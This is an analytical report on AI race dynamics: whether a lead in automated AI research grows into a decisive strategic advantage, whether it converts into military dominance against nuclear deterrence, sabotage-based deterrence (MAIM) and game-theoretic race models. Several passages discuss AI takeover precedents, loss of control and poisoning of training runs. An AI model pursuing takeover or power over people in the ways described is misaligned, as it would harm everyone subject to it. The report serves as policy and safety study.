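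So far, the use of agents has grown much faster than the pace of progress. According to Infobae, each researcher's agents did 5.7 working days' worth of work per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) states that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. Taken at face value, these figures imply a speed-up of about 17 per cent, but they cover different periods and come from different versions of the index. Also, much of the research done in October will only show up in later models.

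Epoch AI had found an earlier acceleration that began with the reasoning models of 2024. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that this acceleration may be weaker in fields where answers are harder to check than in programming and mathematics.

People who work with AI report larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which technical workers put their own speed-up at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly four times. But faster coding does not speed up the development of a new model by the same factor. OpenAI's explanation, summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), is that tasks that are hard to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time, and that compute could matter more as other bottlenecks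 ease. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### What faster progress does to a lead

If a follower is six months behind and ability doubles every six months, the leader's models are twice as able as the follower's. Suppose the leader's AI then becomes good enough to do the research, and the leader's doubling time falls to one month. The follower reaches that point six months later. By then the leader's models have doubled in ability six times and the follower's once, so the gap has grown from 2-fold to 64-fold. From then on, both developers' models double in ability every month, so the gap stays at 64-fold and the leader is still six months ahead.

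But the two developers might speed up on the same date, perhaps because the leader sells its AI to the follower's researchers or because both learn from the same published work. The follower is still one doubling behind, but a doubling now takes only a month, so the lead shrinks from six months to one while the gap stays at 2-fold. A head start therefore grows much more if each developer's progress depends on its own AI than if it depends on tools and ideas that everyone shares.

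Real leads range from weeks between the top American companies to perhaps eight months or more between the United States and China. Davidson and Houlden note that effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year. The table shows the leader's advantage in effective compute if its lead in calendar time stays fixed while progress speeds up.

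| Clock-time lead | At the recent pace | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 6.8-fold |
| 4 months | 2.2-fold | 10-fold | 2,200-fold |
| 8 months | 4.6-fold | 100-fold | 4.6 million-fold |

An advantage in effective compute differs from an advantage in ability. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. By that guess, a one-month lead would be modest even at ten times the recent pace of progress, while an eight-month lead could be overwhelming.

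Even a huge gap would eventually close, because the leader would approach the limits of software first and slow down while the follower was still progressing fast. If the follower had equally good hardware and stayed four months behind, it would reach the same limits four months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Many people who expect gradual progress conclude that no single project could gain a decisive advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He started from Paul Christiano's expectation that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and argued that a country with a 30-year technological lead during the industrial era could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled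 steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 times as fast, a lead of three years would be enough, and if it were 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would be.

Kokotajlo thought a project could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret. In his model, every project can use all public innovations and its own private ones. The project with the most private innovations makes progress slightly faster than the others, so its lead grows, even if the rest of the world produces far more innovations. He saw no reason for leaks and spying to speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Companies such as DeepMind had gone years without a profit, so a leader could rely on investors' money while it kept its technology to itself.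 He put the chance of one project gaining the ability to take over at more than 30 per cent, even if progress was gradual.

A few months later, Kokotajlo explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in clock time. If a project has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the project is a year ahead. If the rival starts to gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the project about five weeks ahead, and it needs 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

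Kokotajlo illustrated the point with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate up the ramp, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with two projects that keep all their ideas secret. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as if a strong wind supplied 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

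Kokotajlo retracted only part of the argument. He still believed that a lead of four months to three years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage in a faster world, and that such leads were reasonably common. He also guessed, without giving a calculation, that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

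One reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky". A growing gap in ability could be dangerous even as the clock-time lead shrinks, but in the 90 per cent case the gap grows only slightly.

The share of progress that is public may also have fallen since he wrote. Leading labs now keep many of their methods secret and use their newest models internally before release. If AI does more of the research inside each company, less of the leader's acceleration comes from public progress that also helps its rivals. The analogy of the two cars then fits better than that of the wind, though the cars are no longer identical if one developer has far more compute.

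### Why Christiano expects rivals to keep pace

Christiano expects the most capable AI at any moment to be only slightly more capable than its nearest rivals. Before anyone builds AI that is superb at research, several developers will already be using AI that is fairly good at it to speed up their own work. The leader will therefore have to outpace rivals whose research is also speeding up.

In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Christiano argued that secrecy costs more as the technology becomes more valuable. Companies let others use their inventions because customers pay, and that money funds more research. A project that doesn't sell earns less than its rivals and falls behind in compute. If its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could outgrow them by selling products, without hoarding the technology. Kokotajlo answered that investors would fund a company that seemed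 close to human-level AI. He later conceded that if AI made the whole economy boom, investors who could afford to fund the leader one year might not have enough money to do so the next.

Today's companies have largely avoided this choice by selling access to their models while keeping the weights and methods secret. They earn money and give away less than Christiano's argument implies, although rivals can still learn from a model's outputs. But several American companies do this, and they remain close in capability. OpenAI's rapid answer to Claude Mythos Preview fits what Christiano would expect. However, people still supplied most of the important ideas at the time, so it is only weak evidence about what would happen once AI supplied them.

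Christiano also argued that a project with more compute than all others combined would have to account for a large share of the world's spending, and by then it would resemble a coalition of states more than a company. A project could instead have more compute than any single rival while owning only a small part of the total. Christiano asked why, if scale mattered enough for such a project to dominate, nobody had already pooled more money in one project. There is also a second loop through revenue, because better AI earns money that buys more chips. RAND's model of competing economies uses the speed-up from automated research as an input to that loop.

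Christiano made an exception for countries. He agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress sped up. Kokotajlo had suggested that a government might pull ahead by letting its companies sell AI and grow rich, taxing them, and spending the money on a secret project that used everyone's published ideas and shared none of its own.

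## Whether a technical lead converts into military dominance

A large lead in AI would probably give a country much better weapons, but only after it had tested and manufactured them and trained its forces to use them. At present that work takes years, while leads in AI last months. Even a greatly superior force could not safely invade a nuclear-armed country unless it could also prevent nuclear retaliation. Several specialists in nuclear strategy doubt that AI will make this possible. Writers who think AI might do so usually assume a lead of years or a very sudden jump in ability.

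### The case for dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the strongest case in *Situational Awareness* that a technical lead would bring military dominance. He expects superintelligence to give its owner the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night. If they worked on military technology, they could make a century of progress in less than ten years. That would be like an army going from horses and rifles to supersonic fighters and nuclear weapons in a few years. Robot factories would then build the new weapons in enormous numbers.

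Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

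If military technology advanced ten times as fast as normal, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress. But a lead of eight months, the lag that CAISI measured for China's DeepSeek V4, would equal less than seven years. For eight months to equal 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance 30 to 45 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because one side might have superintelligence while the other had AI of roughly human ability. The leader might then shut down its rival's forces by hacking, before anyone had built a new generation of weapons.

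The Gulf War is an imperfect guide to such a contest. The coalition was ahead in weapons it had already bought and practised with, not just in research. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition set out only to drive Iraq from Kuwait, so Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

### From a design to a working force

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that building AGI would not automatically give the United States or China geopolitical dominance. The country that built it would have to use it for tasks that matter, at a lower cost than the alternatives, which might sometimes prove unworkable. He identifies five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth and production, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control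 over the AI, and the political effects that follow. A loss of control could leave the builder weaker than before.

AI can help most with the design of new weapons. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have deployed, but detection technology would be 50 years ahead of what the navy could have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

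Nobody knows whether military science will speed up that much. Pruet and colleagues cite Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They contrast it with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that researchers may keep wrong theories for longer if AI can use them to make good predictions. AI has since made important discoveries in mathematics and cryptography, but those fields need far fewer physical experiments than research on new materials or sensors.

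Testing and procurement are much slower. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2026 that major American weapons programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Even the Pentagon's rapid route allows five years. If AI made the whole process ten times as fast, it would still take more than 14 months, longer than any of the estimates of China's lag given earlier. AI would also speed up some parts more than others. If design, paperwork and decisions took eight of the 12 years, AI that finished them instantly would still leave four years of trials and construction. Governments can move faster in an emergency, though. The United States built its first atomic bombs within about three years of starting the Manhattan Project.

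Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because so much of the cost is office work. In his figures for two American rocket companies, research and development account for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration and sales for 21 to 22 per cent, and production and launches for the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales at no cost, total spending would fall by half to two-thirds. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove two-thirds to four-fifths of production and launch costs, which include materials and manual work as well as engineers' time.

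An army then has to learn to use what it has bought. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months means little when absorption takes years. The more advanced side may not adapt best. According to the US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, constraints in the war with Ukraine forced Russia to make better choices about military AI than better-resourced Western forces have made. A force of autonomous machines would need less retraining than a human army, but its commanders would have to trust machines they had never seen fight.

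Cyberattacks avoid many of these delays because software needs no factory and can be copied immediately. Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that left the victim unable to retaliate with one of its own (Washington Times, 2025).

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that an AI lead would matter most in hacking. But he points out that no cyberattack has yet disabled an enemy's whole society, even though Russia had strong reason to try in Ukraine. Critical systems that aren't connected to outside networks are also hard for hackers to reach. A lead in hacking can also be brief, as Anthropic's was with Claude Mythos Preview.

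### Fighting an opponent that adapts

Greater intelligence helps less in war than in research, because the enemy is trying to be unpredictable. In rock, paper, scissors, even a genius can only break even on average against someone who chooses at random. Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which worked because the French and British were slow to recognise the plan. If they had reacted sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AI might find the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail.

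In Ukraine, both sides have answered new drones with jamming and simple netting. Armies also lose equipment quickly, so even a brilliant AI commander would depend on how fast factories could replace the losses. Weisiger therefore expects AGI to give an army a large advantage over an unprepared opponent but a smaller one over an advanced military.

His evidence comes mostly from wars in which both sides had time to adapt. If the leader's weapons improved every few months, a rival's countermeasures might each arrive too late. The leader's factories, not just its laboratories, would have to keep up that pace.

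### Why nuclear weapons limit the advantage

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Attacking a country that has one is close to suicide, however strong the attacker. The United States divides its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers so that some would survive. Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) therefore argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermined rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

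The political scientist James Fearon defends nuclear deterrence in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that a nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country fighting for survival may outbid a stronger one that has less at stake. AI could therefore make a country far richer and better armed without making it safe for that country to conquer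 a nuclear rival.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours in March 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed three ways an attacker could prevent a nuclear second strike: destroy all the rival's weapons at once, stop the order to retaliate from getting through, or intercept the surviving missiles. With any of these, the attacker would need to be nearly certain that hardly anything would get through. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 12 submarines, and each attempt were independent, its chance of destroying all 12 would be only 54 per cent. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, even 5 per cent of Russia's or China's arsenal could do the United States enormous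 damage.

Fearon doubts that AI could make an attacker confident enough to attack. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform correctly at the same moment, and nobody could rehearse the attack. A simulation would rest on guesses about the defender's hidden weapons. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and isolate its control systems, all of which take much less technology than the attack.

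Killing the defender's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if a nuclear strike destroys the country. The Soviet Union had a system called Dead Hand that was meant to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed the leadership.

Fearon concedes that his argument would fail if AI could secretly control the minds of another country's leaders or officers, though he doubts that it could. He also objects to granting AI every power that the laws of physics allow, because on that assumption no defence could work and discussing policy would be pointless.

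### Whether a large lead could end deterrence

Pimpale believes that cost has protected second-strike capability more than physics has. He says an attacker would have to meet six conditions at once.

1. It stops the defender from launching its missiles on warning of an attack.
2. It finds and destroys the defender's submarines.
3. It finds and destroys the mobile launchers.
4. It destroys the silos.
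5. It intercepts any missiles that survive.
6. It overcomes the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

No country has been able to afford everything it would need to block retaliation. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender has to spend ten times as much as its rival. AI would reverse that ratio if it cut the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000. But the tenfold cut Pimpale forecasts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and Winter-Levy notes that extra decoys often cost far less than extra interceptors. Pimpale's argument is therefore stronger for a leader that is also much richer than its rival and stays ahead for years.

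Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident that deterrence would survive a very fast takeoff, where the outcome would depend on whether AI created new threats faster than other countries could respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, observes that progress has always been slow enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate, but that it might be too fast for this during an intelligence explosion.

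Rivals would see a country building a huge missile defence system or a network of sensors across an ocean, but they might not notice if its AI found more in the intelligence it already collected. Secret progress threatens deterrence more than a visible build-up does, because a country that doesn't know its weapons are exposed has no reason to move them. As a partial precedent, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for a time between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but it was never good enough for a disarming attack. To attack, the leading country would also have to trust that its AI had found every weapon, and launch hundreds of its own on that belief.

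Some strategists think that even an imperfect strike would be valuable. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If so, better AI could make American threats more believable without making war safe. The more common academic view is that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be so terrible that the reduction would hardly matter.

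Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Countries might also spread launch authority among more people or automate retaliation, and either would make accidental war more likely.

### What the leader could win with deterrence intact

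Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a country cares about. America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities over the invasion. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that a country with AGI might therefore win proxy wars even if it could not conquer another nuclear power. They write that if the United States lost the race, it could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so the leading country could gain a great deal of influence without controlling the world.

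Defeating an army is also easier than governing the country afterwards. Weisiger notes that the United States could not impose the kind of government it wanted in Afghanistan or Iraq, though it did not lack military power. AI might make occupation easier. Aschenbrenner expects robotic police and mass surveillance to let a dictator crush opposition at home. An occupying power could use the same tools abroad, but it would first have to manufacture the robots and win the war.

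### The American nuclear monopoly

America's nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, so the monopoly did not let the United States dictate to its main rival. Winter-Levy attributes American restraint partly to ethics and politics, since leaders did not want to start another war and thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack.

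The United States' decision not to attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a democracy may decline to use a great military advantage, especially just after a world war. It is much weaker evidence of how a dictator, or an AI acting for itself, would behave. It is also weaker evidence of what a leader in AI would be able to do. The United States had only one such weapon, and could use it against the Soviet Union only by killing enormous numbers of people. Superintelligence might produce many new weapons, including ways to disable an opponent's forces with few deaths, which a government would find easier to use. However, the nuclear monopoly lasted four years, much longer than any lead that researchers have measured in AI.

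### The Spanish conquests

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report suggesting that the only country with superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". Kokotajlo also treats the conquests as precedents for an AI takeover, but stresses that the Spaniards' technical lead was modest. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200.

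Steel weapons, armour and horses helped the Spanish defeat the Aztec and Inca empires, but they were not enough for a few hundred men to do it alone. Cortés had many thousands of local allies who wanted to be rid of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war and could copy Cortés's tactic of seizing the emperor.

Smallpox also killed huge numbers of people in both empires, and some of Kokotajlo's critics think it explains most of the Spaniards' success. He replied with the case of Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and no help from disease. But because Albuquerque took ports rather than empires, his success is better evidence that a small force can control trade routes than that it can rule a continent.

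The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas weaken the argument that a project must outproduce the rest of the world to dominate it, because the Spaniards used their enemies' own people and divisions against them. But the Aztecs and Incas knew almost nothing about the invaders, whereas the United States, China and Russia watch one another constantly and have nuclear weapons. The closest modern parallel might be an AI, or its owner, winning over rival factions inside other countries. A nuclear arsenal would offer little protection against this, because there would be no invasion to deter and no obvious enemy to strike.

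## How rivals would react before the advantage is decisive

A government that expects the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world has strong reasons to act before anyone builds it. It might rush its own project and cut safety testing, steal the leader's models, or attack the leader's data centres. The expectation could lead governments to do these things even if it is mistaken.

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race between the United States and China. The first is that the country that starts the race loses it. The second is war, because neither side can count its rival's AI as it counts missiles, so both might enter a crisis expecting to win. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The third is that hurried developers lose control of their AI, which would harm both countries. In a 2023 survey,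 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and the United States has let Nvidia ship some powerful chips to China. But China might feel forced to race if it concluded that the United States was racing.

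### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival finish building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reason that a rival close to superintelligence threatens other states' survival whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, and that those states will therefore disable the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

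A rival state would probably start with spying and covert sabotage. A blackmailed employee could corrupt the training data, or hackers could degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs are unpredictable, so the victim might not suspect an attack. If sabotage failed, the state could openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centre would offer some protection, but construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction.

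There are precedents for wanting to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, but that governments must work to keep it stable. They recommend that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. They also recommend that governments agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

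### Whether the threat would work

Deterrence requires both sides to know what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a project can approach superintelligence without any single visible step. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training its own successor looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. A government that set a low threshold for attack would have to strike ordinary commercial projects, while a rival undergoing an intelligence explosion might pass a high threshold before anyone could respond.

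The rival also has to believe the threat is real. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over research that seems harmless, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if the other country's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, but by then there might be very little time to act.

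Hacking is a more believable threat than bombing, but it might not do enough damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that cyberattacks have rarely caused severe, targeted damage, even in wars involving states skilled at them. A project that used many AIs to find and repair its own security flaws would be even harder to hack. Its rivals might then be left with only missiles, and a mistaken report could lead them to strike the wrong data centre. Sabotage also does not stop progress in algorithms and chips, which would eventually let developers do without huge data centres.

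Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, because even a temporary delay would give people time to make AI safer. The objections are much stronger against a stable standoff than against sabotage itself. A government can secretly sabotage a rival's training run without announcing a threshold or convincing anyone of its resolve, and doing so could erase much of a lead of only a few months.

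### How theft and attack limit a lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a leader would struggle to get far enough ahead to dominate, even if deterrence failed. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country with today's AI but not one that is only slightly behind. If capability were measured in levels, the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15.

Theft makes a decisive lead difficult to gain. Most experts put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where level 5 can withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. Companies could not reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes. A rival that could steal the leader's model weights might catch up whenever it fell too far behind. If theft failed and defeat looked imminent, the rival would have a strong incentive to attack the leader's data centres.

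An intelligence explosion would weaken this argument, because stolen models would quickly go out of date. If the leader's AI doubled in ability every month, a model stolen four months ago would be one-sixteenth as able as the newest one, unless the thief had improved it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the builder more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. They concede that AI could help developers defend against theft.

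### A race model with numbers

Advocates of racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, but both score higher if neither races than if both do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of these numbers. They cut each country's payoff to 1 if both race, because a race is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because winning may not bring dominance. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races.

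In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when it makes sense for a state to race to build superintelligence and when it makes sense to pause. In their model, two states choose once, at the same time. A state gets 1 if it builds superintelligence first and safely, and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 0 the loser does as well as the winner, and at W = 1 it gets nothing. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of the system, in which case both states lose C. At C = 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

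Suppose the states are equally capable and W is 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that secretly raced would raise its chance of winning to about 82 per cent, and its expected payoff would be 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.59, in which case neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

The general condition for a state to keep a mutual pause is

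C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1

P is the state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, s is the chance that a racer stays in control (0.85), and B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much racing helps. The larger σ is, the less racing improves a state's chance of winning. A second formula gives the higher level of C at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds.

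| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both keep a mutual pause if C is at least | Each pauses even if the other races if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Both states race below the first threshold and pause above the second. Between the two thresholds, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, that middle range is wide, so two states could still race even if they agreed that losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good.

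Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their equations one of the states always builds it, and σ works more like luck in deciding which. At σ = 0.2, racing against a paused equal raises a state's chance of winning to only 68 per cent. The model leaves out uncertainty about who is ahead, which Roussel and colleagues expect would make a pause stable in more cases.

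The results change if one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The follower can raise its chance from 10 to 33 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so unless C is at least 3.66. The leader prefers to pause, whatever the follower does, once C reaches 0.97. If C is 2, the leader pauses and the follower races, whereas two equal states could have kept a mutual pause. So a larger lead makes it safer for the leader to pause but harder to persuade the follower to do the same.

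The model may make pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that whoever wins after pausing builds superintelligence without risk. It still shows that racing is not always in a state's interest, even when the loser gets nothing. Much depends on how leaders judge W and C. President Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" amounts to setting W at 1, as The New Indian Express observes. Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C have been rising since 2023, citing warnings from researchers, opinion polls and the creation of public AI safety institutes.

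### A model in which the danger makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In this model, which first appeared in December 2025, the size of a possible catastrophe has no effect on whether states race. Each of two states decides whether to deploy AGI first. If it does, it expects

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and if the other state does, it expects

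SπV − (1 − π)D.

V is the value of the prize, S the second mover's share, π the chance that the AGI is safe, D each state's loss in a catastrophe, and I the cost of deployment. A state faces the same expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, whether it goes first or second, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. It prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π).

For example, let deployment cost 1, a catastrophe cost 20 and the chance of safety be 80 per cent, and let the second mover get nothing. Each state prefers to go first if the prize exceeds 1.25, but deployment is worth its risks only if the prize exceeds 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because states deploy there even though they expect to lose by doing so. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe to 40 raises the upper limit to 11.25 and leaves the lower one at 1.25.

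The assumption that the second mover gets almost nothing makes going first as tempting as possible. If the second mover got a quarter of the prize, the suicide region would shift to prizes worth between 2.5 and 8.3. The region would disappear if the second mover's share reached about 44 per cent, and with an equal split nobody would gain by going first. Tan therefore recommends treaties that share the benefits of AGI, along with large deposits that developers would forfeit if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate.

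The second mover's small share cannot fully explain why the two models differ. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the loser also gets nothing when W is 1, yet a mutual pause can hold. In Tan's comparison, if one state holds back, its rival deploys immediately at the same risk. If holding back could persuade the rival to wait until the technology was safer, the expected losses would no longer cancel out. Tan's result therefore applies best to the last stage of a race, when each side expects the other to deploy at any moment. Tan contrasts it with an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race starts and can hold back if the harm from losing control would exceed the gain from moving first.

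A state's confidence in its own safety work makes the race worse. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has an 85 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 per cent. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 20, deploying before its rival reduces the state's expected loss by 2. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy first even if the prize for winning were worth nothing.

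### Preparing to come second

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April, propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster during the transition to AGI, whoever builds it first. Under their strategy, the country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. It would not try to win a race or restrict the pace of progress.

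If resilience worked, coming second would be less dangerous, which means a lower W in Roussel and colleagues' model. Cutting W from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves the C that two equal states need to keep a mutual pause. But fortifying data centres as part of resilience would conflict with Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to leave them vulnerable. A rival might see the fortifications as insurance or as preparation for a bid for dominance.

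*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that accumulating risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology could create conditions for rivals to cooperate.

### How far a lead lets democracies slow down

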